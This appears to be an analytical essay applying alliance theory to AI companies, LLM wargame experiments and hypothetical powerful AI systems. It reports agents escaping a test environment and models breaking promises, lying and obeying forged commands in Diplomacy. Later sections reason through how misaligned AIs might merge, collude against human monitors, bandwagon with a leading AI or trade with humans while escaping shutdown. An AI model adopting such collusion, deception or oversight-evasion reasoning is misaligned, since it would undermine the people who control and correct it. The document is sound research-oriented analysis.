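Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer cannot reserve the benefits for coalition members. This removes one reason to keep the coalition small, but also gives each company a reason to let others pay to develop the model.

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 members, including AMD, Intel, NASA and several universities, and it later grew to more than 140. Its members wanted open development to remain a serious alternative to the closed models of OpenAI and Google. Joining required little of them, and they did not have to train or fund a common model. The alliance mostly worked on tools, tests and advocacy, while Meta paid for its own Llama models.

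Nvidia's Nemotron coalition, announced in March 2026, is smaller and has a more specific task. Its eight members include Mistral, Perplexity, Thinking Machines Lab and Cursor, whose code editor works with several companies' AI models. Nvidia and Mistral planned to train the first model on Nvidia's computers, and Nvidia said it would release the model openly.

Suppose a model costs 100 to train and would be worth 15 to each of ten developers. Together they would gain 150, but none would pay for it alone. If the model also brought Nvidia 120 in extra chip sales, Nvidia would pay for it even if nobody else contributed. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a group can obtain a shared benefit if one member gains enough from it to provide it alone, and Nvidia seems to be such a member.

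The other members of the Nvidia-led coalition bandwagoned with the strongest chip company for gain. Their models, however, trailed the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so they were the weaker side in that market. The same partnership can therefore be bandwagoning in one market and balancing in another. At the same time, the UALink group was trying to reduce Nvidia's lead in interconnects.

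### OpenAI and Cursor

An acquisition can quickly rearrange a company's partnerships, as Cursor's case shows. SpaceX, which had combined with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, announced in June that it would buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares (Shah and Kalia). According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding product that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX and Cursor had already been training a model together, so Cursor had begun to develop an alternative to its suppliers before it lost one of them.

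SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end Cursor's contract, proposing 12 November as the shutoff date, and would not supply future models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms.

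OpenAI also had a competitive motive. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthens Codex, OpenAI's own coding product, and makes access to models a means of competing. But Codex and Cursor were already competing while OpenAI supplied Cursor, so their rivalry cannot explain the timing. Cursor's change of owner can explain it, although the change made Cursor both a customer OpenAI distrusted and a much richer competitor.

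In landscape theory, OpenAI's propensity to work with Cursor went from positive to negative when SpaceX bought Cursor. The theory then correctly predicts that OpenAI and Cursor will separate, but an analyst could not have foreseen the purchase from the earlier propensities. The contract allowed OpenAI to leave, so its exit was not abandonment in the sense of a broken promise. The break was also incomplete, because developers could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts.

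A company that resells models from several suppliers is acceptable to all of them partly because it is independent. A buyer can therefore lose some of those suppliers by acquiring it, much as a state that takes over a neutral neighbour may lose the trade that the neighbour's neutrality brought.

### A coalition to slow down

In September 2026 several of these rivals supported a common limit on their own progress. They had disagreed in June, when, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI thought democratic governments should set the rules.

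In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that companies might have to pace development. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those who signed.

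In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed first giving independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access to each company's systems. He then called for coordination within the industry and, after that, between countries. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk also responded favourably.

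This fits Walt's idea of balancing against threat, except that the threat comes from the companies' own products. It also reverses the usual reasoning about coalition size, because if any company that keeps racing can create the danger, a coalition that leaves one out has not won. The minimal winning coalition is then every company at the frontier, however many there are. But a coalition that needs every member is fragile. If four companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping their promises, the chance that all four do is 66%. For eight companies, it is 43%. The three chief executives who supported Amodei's essay, himself included, all run American companies, so a coalition of their firms would not be enough if Chinese developers could catch up.

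A pact to slow down may also protect whoever is ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the accompanying regulation would burden new companies more than established ones. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. These objections show that the leaders could profit from a slowdown, but they don't show that the leaders invented the danger. OpenAI and SpaceX supported the proposal although it might freeze Anthropic's lead, which is some evidence that they took the danger seriously. But they endorsed the general idea, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, which are much smaller commitments than delaying a product while a rival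 goes ahead.

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI (human-level AI) before OpenAI does, and to start helping that project. This would be bandwagoning for the sake of safety. But OpenAI can easily avoid keeping the promise, because it decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI and cautious enough to deserve help.

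### What antitrust law allows

An agreement to slow down is also legally risky. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but treat agreements to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for them. Courts could treat a joint pause this way. A company that pauses alone has made no agreement, but it may lose its lead to a competitor. Features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an agreement existed.

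A safety defence might not help even if a court agreed to weigh benefits and harms. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead considers it more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with a common auditor, which would test the models and trigger pauses. But one company's failed test could stop another's work, so the contracts might function as a single agreement.

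Amodei had asked for a narrow government waiver for some safety conversations. Two days after his essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint's weakness is that endorsing an idea and discussing safety do not amount to agreeing on a slower pace.

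Lehane said companies did not need an antitrust waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Officials mostly agreed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any company with a concern, and pointed to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. That policy would cover a warning about a dangerous flaw, but not necessarily an agreement about when to release a model. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says existing protection for joint research is only partial. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

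Felstead would prefer a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified danger levels, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. The law would also make the coalition more reliable, because each American company would know that the government could punish a rival that did not stop. Foreign developers could still continue unless their governments adopted the same rule.

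## Experiments with language models as rival powers

Language models can also play the rival powers. An experimenter tells several copies of a model that they are competing states, or players in a similar contest, and records what they choose. The experimenter can then repeat the game with a single change, such as removing one power, which is impossible with a historical case like the summer of 1914. The main difficulty is that the models were trained on histories of 1914 and theories of alliance, so a familiar answer may come from that training rather than from the situation in the game.

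### Advice to states

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested how seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, advised states in 400 scenarios written by experts. A hundred scenarios concerned alliances. In each, the model had to choose between balancing and one alternative, which was bandwagoning, buck-passing or "power maximization" (seeking dominance). The researchers varied the countries in each scenario, producing an average of about 120 questions per alliance scenario.

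All seven models recommended balancing most often to each of the five main countries (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and India). This is weaker support for balancing than it appears, because the format almost guaranteed it. Every question offered a choice between balancing and one of three alternatives. If each alternative appeared in a third of the questions, a model that rejected balancing 70% of the time, whatever the alternative, would still choose balancing in 30% of its answers and each alternative in only about 23%. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the format partly explains the high rate of balancing.

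The wording may also have favoured balancing. One published scenario uses the words "balance" and "bandwagon", which a model could recognise from a textbook. In some questions, balancing was also the moderate choice. The researchers defined it as a marginal increase in strength or an alliance, and defined power maximization as an aggressive attempt to overturn the status quo. In the questions about intervening abroad, the same models chose a large intervention less often when a smaller one was available.

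Jensen and colleagues tested the commercial models in December 2024 and kept most of the scenarios private so that they could use them to test newer models. Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### War among two and three players

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini play a simple version of the security dilemma. In each period, every player either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. The best result for a player is to attack while the others do nothing. Peace comes next, then mutual attack, and the worst result is to do nothing while another player attacks. All the players in a game were copies of the same model, and each model played each version 20 times.

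| Version | Games ending in war | Wars that began in the first period | Players that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 | 49% |
| Three players, length unknown | 65 of 80 (81.3%) | 59 | 62% |
| Two players, told there are ten periods | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 | 83% |
| Two players with public messages, length unknown | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 | 26% |

Chupilkin concludes that multipolarity makes war more likely. But a third player raises the chance of war even if nobody becomes more aggressive, simply because one more player might attack. If players attack independently, and two of them produce war at a rate of *w*<sub>2</sub>, three should produce it at a rate of

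$$w_3 = 1-(1-w_2)^{3/2}$$

With *w*<sub>2</sub> at 65%, this gives 79%, close to the 81.3% observed, so headcount seems to explain nearly all of the rise. However, the calculation treats four very different models as one. Chupilkin's figures allow a separate calculation for each model.

| Model | War with two players | Predicted with three | Observed with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 100% |
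| Gemini | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 65% | 71% | 81% |

Having more players who might attack now explains only about six of the 16 percentage points. It could barely raise the rate of war for GPT-5 and Gemini, which already fought in almost every two-player game, and could not raise it at all for Sonnet, which never attacked in the two-player game. Most of the remaining rise comes from Sonnet, which went to war in six of its 20 three-player games, so the evidence that multipolarity made players more aggressive depends heavily on those six games.

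Such an effect could arise because an additional rival raises a player's risk of being attacked, which gives it more reason to strike first. If each rival has a 20% chance of attacking, the risk is 20% with one rival and 36% with two. The models' written reasoning changed slightly in this direction, as Chupilkin classed 28% of the entries as precautionary in the two-player games and 34% in the three-player games.

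The game still omits most of what alliance theories say about a third power. No player is stronger than another, an attack has no particular target, and players cannot form alliances. The third player can only be a threat, whereas in Europe it could also be an ally.

First-period wars fell from 51 to 33 when players could message each other, even though they could read the messages only from the second period onwards. The fall must therefore have come from telling the players that they could communicate. Only one war began after the first period in either version, so there were few later wars for the messages themselves to prevent.

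### Seven powers on a board

The board game Diplomacy allows alliances. Seven European powers negotiate in private and then submit their moves simultaneously, and a power wins by controlling 18 supply centres. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues built software that lets language models play the game without special training. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open-weight model.

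After negotiating, the powers rated one another on a scale from enemy to ally. As the tested models gained supply centres, almost all of them increasingly rated the other powers as enemies, while the other powers' ratings of them stayed more neutral. If the weaker powers had been balancing, they would probably have turned hostile at least as quickly as the leader. But the ratings do not show who fought whom, and a small model may have been slow to detect the threat.

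Two games show other responses to unequal strength. In one, Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, played France and ordered Italy, played by Devstral-Small, to withdraw its armies. Italy complied, but France later invaded it anyway. In the other, Kimi-K2 played Turkey, and o3, a stronger OpenAI model, played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Turkey gave it up although it could have defended itself. Russia kept attacking. As Russia eliminated it, Turkey passed on information about Italy's plans.

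In these games, Kimi-K2 preyed on a weaker player and submitted to a stronger one. Schweller would call Turkey's choice capitulation rather than bandwagoning, because Turkey gained nothing and acted under threat. Duffy and colleagues picked these games as illustrations, and Kimi-K2 played a different country in each, so the games do not establish that it usually behaves this way.

The researchers also staged a coalition of all six other powers against a weak Turkey and told Turkey to break it up. Lies improved another power's attitude in 11% of attempts, while a forged administrator's command, which the recipients had no reason to obey, did so in 31%. Mistral-Small, another small model, played all six, and more capable models might resist better. Still, theories written for states do not consider that a power could lose allies to forged commands.

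The models also often broke their promises. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether four models did what they had promised, and the average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. The models broke most promises to join an attack or support another power's units, but kept most promises to stay neutral. Staying neutral often requires no action, while support requires a correctly written order. Models often got such orders wrong, so some of the broken promises may have been mistakes rather than betrayals.

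The players' aggression was partly a response to their instructions. The standard prompt gave each power the goal of world domination and the instruction to "expand aggressively". When the researchers made the wording much more forceful, Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from three in ten games to nine in ten.

### How training changes talk of alliances

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of language that became more or less common as an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, learned Diplomacy by trial and error. The model's reward depended mainly on the supply centres it gained or lost. The researchers then showed people two short extracts and asked which came from later in training, first without a hint and then with a description of one pattern.

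The model's clearest change was to divide the map into "your area" and "my area". People given this as a clue picked the later extract every time, compared with about half the time without it. The model also seemed to talk more about alliances against shared enemies, and that clue raised accuracy to 75%. Each result rests on few answers, because the study collected only 277 for 18 patterns. The researchers also suspected that the model had learned to propose pacts while secretly planning to attack, but this clue did not significantly improve the accuracy of automated judges.

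An appeal to unite against a common enemy sounds like balancing, while an offer to divide the map is closer to the Soviet-German pact of 1939. The study measured only the wording, not which powers the model sided with or whether it opposed the leader. The games were short, which probably left little time for a dominant power to emerge. The reward also included a small bonus for each message, and the model learned to send duplicates, so the bonus may explain some of the growth in diplomatic talk.

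### Choosing teams and sharing a resource

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied how agents divide themselves into teams when no power threatens them. The agents ran on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 and differed in their skills at mathematics, facts and logic. A division was stable if no agent preferred to move to another team or work alone. The agents formed a stable division in 41.8% of cases with a standard prompt, 58.4% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 73.2% with a prompt that guided them through a structured comparison of the possible teams.

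Stable teams are not necessarily good ones, since an agent that consistently prefers a poor team also makes the division stable. In this game, a team's value is the average of its best score in each skill, minus a penalty that rises quickly with size. In the researchers' example, a pair is worth 0.10 per member and all three agents together only 0.02. By the same formula, each agent would be worth about 0.3 alone, so all three would do best without partners. This agrees with McKelvey and Smith's result that coalitions stay as small as possible when value per member falls with size, but it is not evidence about balancing.

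*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) compares groups of four agents with equal power to groups in which one agent has more. The agents draw money from a shared pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original $120, but the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. In one unequal version, a "boss" moves last, after seeing what the others took. In another, a "king" also moves last and can take everything that remains.

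Six of the models tested were each run five times per version. The pool lasted all 12 rounds in 27 of 30 runs among equals, 14 of 30 with a boss and seven of 30 with a king. The weaker agents had little chance to resist, because they chose without seeing one another's decisions and could not form an alliance or punish the king. The experiment therefore shows that many models will exploit a dominant position, but not whether the weaker agents would combine against them if they could.

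It also shows that exploitation can be irrational. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. A king that took the whole $120 at the start would earn $40 once. If nobody took anything, each agent would earn $30 a round, or $360 over the game. When GPT-4o-mini played the king, it still took 96% of what the others left.

### Textbooks, prompts and dispositions

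In these experiments, some players submitted to a stronger one and some preyed on weaker ones, but researchers did not count how often weaker players united against a leader when they were free to do so. It is also unclear why the models acted as they did. They may reproduce what their training text says about international politics, follow the incentives in the prompt, or have dispositions that persist across situations.

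Some results suggest that the models rely on learned associations. In Jensen and colleagues' questions about the use of force, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern largely remained when the researchers compared only scenarios that all five countries shared. A model that considered only the strategic situation would have ignored the countries' names. In Chupilkin's games with a known end, several models explicitly used backward induction, a standard argument in game theory. The argument starts from the last period, when a player has no future cooperation to protect, and works backward to the conclusion that players should attack from the beginning.

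Sonnet's behaviour depended heavily on how the game was described. It never attacked in the two-player game of unknown length, but it went to war in all 20 games when the prompt specified exactly ten periods. Sonnet may have been responding to incentives or repeating a textbook argument, since both lead to the same choice. Borah's results count against incentives as a complete explanation, because taking everything usually made the king poorer.

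The best evidence that models have dispositions is that they behaved differently under identical instructions. Across the four versions of Chupilkin's game, GPT-5 went to war in 96% of games and Sonnet in 33%. But in Borah's game, GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run when it played among equals or as boss, though in none when it played as king. Any disposition it has must therefore be narrower than a general tendency toward conflict.

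The earlier example of four powers could provide a better test. D, the weakest, does best by joining A, the strongest, in a single contest with spoils shared by strength, but often has more reason to join B and C if the winners may fight each other next. An experimenter could run both versions, first as a contest between states and then as an unfamiliar story that avoids words such as "balance" and "attack". The explanations lead to different predictions:

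| Explanation | Change the story but not the rules | Change the rules but not the story | Change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating textbooks | D's choice changes | Little effect | Little effect if the models read similar texts |
| Following incentives | Little effect | D changes partners | Little effect among capable models |
| Stable dispositions | Little effect | Little effect | D's choice changes |

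All three may contribute, so measuring the size of each effect would be more informative than looking for a single cause. The experimenter would also need to repeat the test on new models, because most of those in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and a disposition that disappears in the next version is of little use for forecasting.

The players should also come from different developers. In Chupilkin's two-player games, 49% of players attacked and 65% of games ended in war. If the players had chosen independently, 74% of games would have. The actual rate was lower because copies of the same model tend to attack or hold back together. A coalition of such copies might look united only because its members reason alike, and it could break up once a different model joined.

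## Whether powerful AI systems would balance, bandwagon or merge

Nobody can yet observe AI systems that control their own resources and cannot be overruled by humans. Writers who ask how such systems would treat one another rely on game theory and economics, and assume that each system has lasting goals and chooses whatever best achieves them. Current models fit this assumption only loosely, since their choices in experiments change with the wording of the game. Unlike states, future systems might also be able to merge, replacing themselves with one agent that pursues an agreed combination of their goals.

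### Bargains that beat fighting

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both should prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail to reach one. Suppose A would defeat B with a probability of 0.6, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is better for both. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c<sub>A</sub>* and *c<sub>B</sub>* are the costs of war to each side, both prefer to give A a share *x* when

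$$p-c_A < x < p+c_B$$

Here *c<sub>A</sub>* is 0.12 and *c<sub>B</sub>* is 0.08. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 0.72 to 0.92, so even a very unequal pair can gain from a deal.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational opponents might still fight, one of which is private information. If B believes it would win with a probability of 0.7, it expects 0.56 from war, and no split can give A 0.48 and B 0.56. Opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so one must know something the other does not. Telling each other may not help, because each side gets a better deal by exaggerating its strength. AI systems might do better by letting each other inspect their code or run tests. But a system that proves it can break into a rival's computers also shows the rival what to repair.

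The other reason is that neither side can bind itself to keep a bargain. Suppose A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. B could get 0.32 by fighting now but only 0.08 by fighting after the shift, when A would have no reason to offer it much more than that. A could compensate B by letting it have everything until the shift. If half the prize's value comes before the shift, B would get 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.54 and have no reason to fight. If only a tenth does, B would get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.17, so it would do better by fighting now. An AI system with goals for the distant future would be in the second situation, because nearly everything it valued would come after the shift.

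Fearon was less convinced that wars happen because a prize cannot be divided, since the two sides could hold a lottery for it or add side payments. Powell (2006) argued that indivisibility is another commitment problem, because a lottery would work if each side could trust the other to accept losing.

Distrust can stop negotiations before they start. Fearon writes in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that the Allies made Hitler no serious offers and demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943, largely because they thought he would break any deal. But Fearon notes that many long wars end in negotiated settlements, so the difficulty of enforcing a deal does not always prevent one.

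### Building a joint successor

Merging would remove the need to keep enforcing a bargain. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, started with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, which means continually bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which avoids this but means supervising managers and employees with their own interests. Two AI systems could avoid both problems by building a third system that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it all their information and assets. They would only have to check the new system once, while building it.

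Dai suggested that any society of AI systems might therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The blogger Beren (2026), in an essay labelled "wildly speculative", similarly argues that human organisations don't grow into one mind because communicating and coordinating are difficult, and that both would be much easier for AI systems.

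Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* lists problems that a singleton could prevent, including arms races and a race to colonise space that would waste its resources. His 2014 book on superintelligence, summarised in Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), considers how a world with several superintelligent systems might end up with one. One system could gain a decisive lead through a second technological leap, or the systems could unite by treaty. A merger is more permanent than a treaty because the original parties no longer exist separately and cannot withdraw.

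The founders have to agree on how much each one's goals will count. If *u<sub>A</sub>* and *u<sub>B</sub>* measure how well an outcome serves each founder, the successor maximises

$$U = w\,u_A+(1-w)\,u_B$$

Neither founder should accept less than it could get by fighting. In the first example, they might share equally the 0.20 that war would destroy, so A would get 0.58 and B 0.42. The weights needed to produce these shares depend on how each founder's utility rises with resources, as well as on bargaining power. If each founder's utility is the logarithm of its share, so that extra resources matter less and less, a weight of 0.58 gives A exactly 58%. If utility is proportional to resources, the same weight gives A everything, because each unit adds more to *U* when the successor spends it on A's goal.

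The usual argument for a weighted sum is John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955. It assumes that the preferences of each individual and of the group fit expected-utility theory, and that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. If the group is also indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem does not determine the weights or give any member a reason to join the group.

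Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described cases in which AIs would refuse to merge if their successor maximized a weighted sum of their goals. One AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60% turned into staples, and neither values anything less. A successor that weighted the two goals equally would pursue whichever had the slightly better chance of success. The AI whose goal would be dropped could foresee this and would refuse to merge.

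Both founders might accept a coin toss, but under standard theory a coin toss is never better than the better of its two outcomes, so the successor would have no reason to hold one. The founders would have to build the toss into the successor as a fixed rule. This would also solve the problem Powell identified with lotteries, because the successor would toss the coin after both founders had handed over their assets, when the loser could no longer fight.

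Different beliefs cause a similar problem. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them, and trying a combination costs 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance and expect 1.35 from trying it, which is less than the cost, so it would leave the safe shut. The two AIs would do better with a successor that judged each one's interests by that AI's own beliefs and so tried both combinations.

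Checking the successor is probably the hardest step. Dai thought it would be easier to verify a new system during construction than to prove what code an existing one was running. But developers today train neural networks instead of writing goals into them, and nobody can reliably read a network's goals from its trained parameters. A successor could pass every test and still favour one founder in a situation the tests did not cover. A founder could also secretly keep a copy of itself or some of its hardware.

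AI systems that build other AI systems may face the same control problem as human developers. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) cites Joshua Gans's 2018 argument that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might not try to seize all resources, because it might be unable to control the other AIs it used to do so.

The check has to be more reliable when war would destroy less. B gets 0.42 from an honest merger, 0.32 from war and nothing if A has rigged the successor, so it should merge if the chance of rigging is below 24%. If war would destroy only 5% of the prize, B could expect 0.38 from fighting and 0.405 from an honest merger, so it should merge only if that chance is below about 6%.

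Dai also considered agents that cannot merge but can modify themselves to share a combined goal. They might need a trusted third party to confirm that each had made the change. Once only two blocs remained, they would have no third party, so consolidation might stop there.

### Why a weaker system might side with humans

A weaker AI system that cannot safely merge with a stronger rival could help that rival win, but it would then face the winner alone, as D would face A in the example of four powers. The winner could delete it and take over its hardware. Humans might be useful allies against such a rival while they control chip factories, power stations and data centres.

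Suppose a leading AI has 40 points of strength, a weaker AI has 30 and humans have 30, and the winners divide the spoils in proportion to their strength. If its partners kept their promises, the weaker AI would get 43% of the spoils by joining the leader and 50% by joining the humans. If the leader were 30% likely to discard it after winning, its expected share from that alliance would fall to 30%. It should then side with the humans unless they were more than 40% likely to shut it down afterwards.

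Humans would struggle to make that promise believable. A developer can retire a model that has helped it, and courts do not let the model enforce a contract in its own name. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, to give both sides more to gain from peaceful dealings. But a system might doubt that governments would respect these rights once they no longer needed its help. A hostile system could also use property rights to gather resources for a later attack.

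Private information would also complicate such deals. Commenting on a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about deals with early misaligned AI systems, one reader warned that a system could exaggerate the danger from its successor. Humans might then give it too much in return, or stop developing AI unnecessarily.

Humans would have a better chance of finding allies if some systems were at least partly aligned with them. Such systems might disagree about many things but share the aim of human survival. A system without that aim would value humans only for what they could contribute. In the example, if human strength fell below 10 points while the others kept theirs, the humans and the weaker AI could no longer match the leader.

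AI systems could in principle keep balancing against each other indefinitely. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) contrasts a future in which one AI controls everything with one in which many remain in a more or less stable equilibrium. The second future can last only if each system keeps finding partners strong enough to stop the leader and no group of partners merges into a new leader.

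### When joining the leader makes sense

An AI that seized a data centre could start running copies of itself there almost at once, whereas a conquering state usually has to govern a hostile population before it gains much strength from new territory. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) recounts the argument that imbalances of power reinforce themselves. If a weaker system expects the leader to outgrow any possible coalition within weeks, it may do best to make terms while it still has something to offer.

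Easy copying also makes the leader's promises harder to believe. A leader that can fill any computer with its own copies has little need for a partner after victory, and perhaps not much before it. The weaker system could demand its share of the gains in advance, as Hungary received land before it formally joined the Axis, but the leader could still take back anything it gave.

Shared goals could make such promises unnecessary. Suppose B values a world run by A at *v*, where a world run by B is worth 1. With the odds and costs of war from the first example, B should surrender if

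$$v > 0.32+0.48v$$

When *v* is above about 0.62, B would do better by letting A win than by fighting, even if A promised it nothing. Copies with the same goals could even sacrifice themselves for one another, since each would achieve what it wanted if another copy survived.

Two systems from the same developer might have goals this similar, because they would share much of their training. But even identical copies would compete if each wanted computing capacity for itself. A system may also be unable to tell how similar another system's goals are. Another reader of the Redwood post pointed out that a system unsure of its own values could still expect other misaligned systems to arrive at similar ones after reflection. If it were wrong, it would end up helping a rival.

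### Preventing collusion by design

The arguments so far assume that people build AI systems with lasting goals and let them deal with one another freely. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed organising advanced AI as a set of services instead of a single agent. AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates his argument and divides a large task into roles. Some models propose competing plans, and humans choose a plan with advice from other models. Specialised systems then carry out small parts of the plan, while others monitor the work and report to humans.

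Drexler argues that developers can make collusion among powerful AI systems very difficult. Collusion is harder when many systems with different histories and opposing objectives would all have to cooperate. Developers can also limit how the systems communicate, give each only the information its task requires, and have it answer each question separately, with no memory of earlier ones. These measures often have other benefits. For example, competing proposals and independent critics should improve answers even when the systems have no tendency to collude.

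The chance that an AI system will expose a plot depends more on how diverse the potential plotters are than on how many there are. Suppose ten systems could join a plot and each has an independent 20% chance of exposing it. The plot then stays secret about 11% of the time. If the ten are copies that always make the same choice, it stays secret 80% of the time. Drexler accepts that an overseer may have to treat several copies as one source of information.

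One reply is that superintelligent systems would all gain by cooperating, and might find a way to do so that less capable designers had not foreseen. They might predict one another's choices without exchanging messages. This seems most plausible for copies of one system, or for just two systems, such as a pair debating before a human judge. It is less plausible for a large group of systems with different training and little information about who else is involved.

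Another reply is that, in practice, many language models learn from much of the same text, and companies connect them to the internet because customers find that useful. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, so limits on communication may fail even when a developer intends to keep them.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements can prevent collusion, so failures of other arrangements do not refute him. They do show that preventing collusion depends heavily on what developers choose to build. His argument is compatible with Dai's, which concerns agents that already own assets and pursue lasting goals of their own. Competition could push companies to build such agents if requiring human approval slowed their products down. Drexler adds that reliable AI would not be enough for safety, because people could still build dangerous systems through malice or incompetence.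 He therefore wants to use advanced AI to develop strong defences against such systems.

### Where humans stand

| Outcome | What it requires | Position of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Goals that the founders can combine, a successor they can check, and no hidden assets | Safe only if the agreed goals protect them |
| Balancing | A leader that the others can still match, and partners that keep their promises | Possible allies while they control something useful |
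| Bandwagoning | A lead that is growing too fast to stop, or similar goals | Dependent on the leader, with few possible allies |
| Separated services | Diverse systems, and developers who keep them apart | In charge of choosing plans |

The economist Robin Hanson argued that humans should care more about whether powerful robots obey the law than about what the robots value. He compares humans to retirees choosing a country to live in. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property, people could live comfortably on their savings. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai objected that systems able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would not have that reason to preserve the laws that protect humans.

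Dai also saw a conflict between merging and human control. A system that lets humans shut it down or change it probably could not merge with one that doesn't, because the other system would not accept humans having that power over their successor. If merging brings a large advantage, a developer that keeps its AI under human control may leave it outside the strongest coalition.

Thompson is more optimistic about humans' bargaining position, even when an AI places no value on their welfare. In his example, humans own zinc that an AI needs to make paperclips. If they can punish theft, and doing so harms them less than the theft does, the AI does better by trading. If they cannot punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI still has reason to limit what it takes, because it would otherwise lose the people who produce what it needs.

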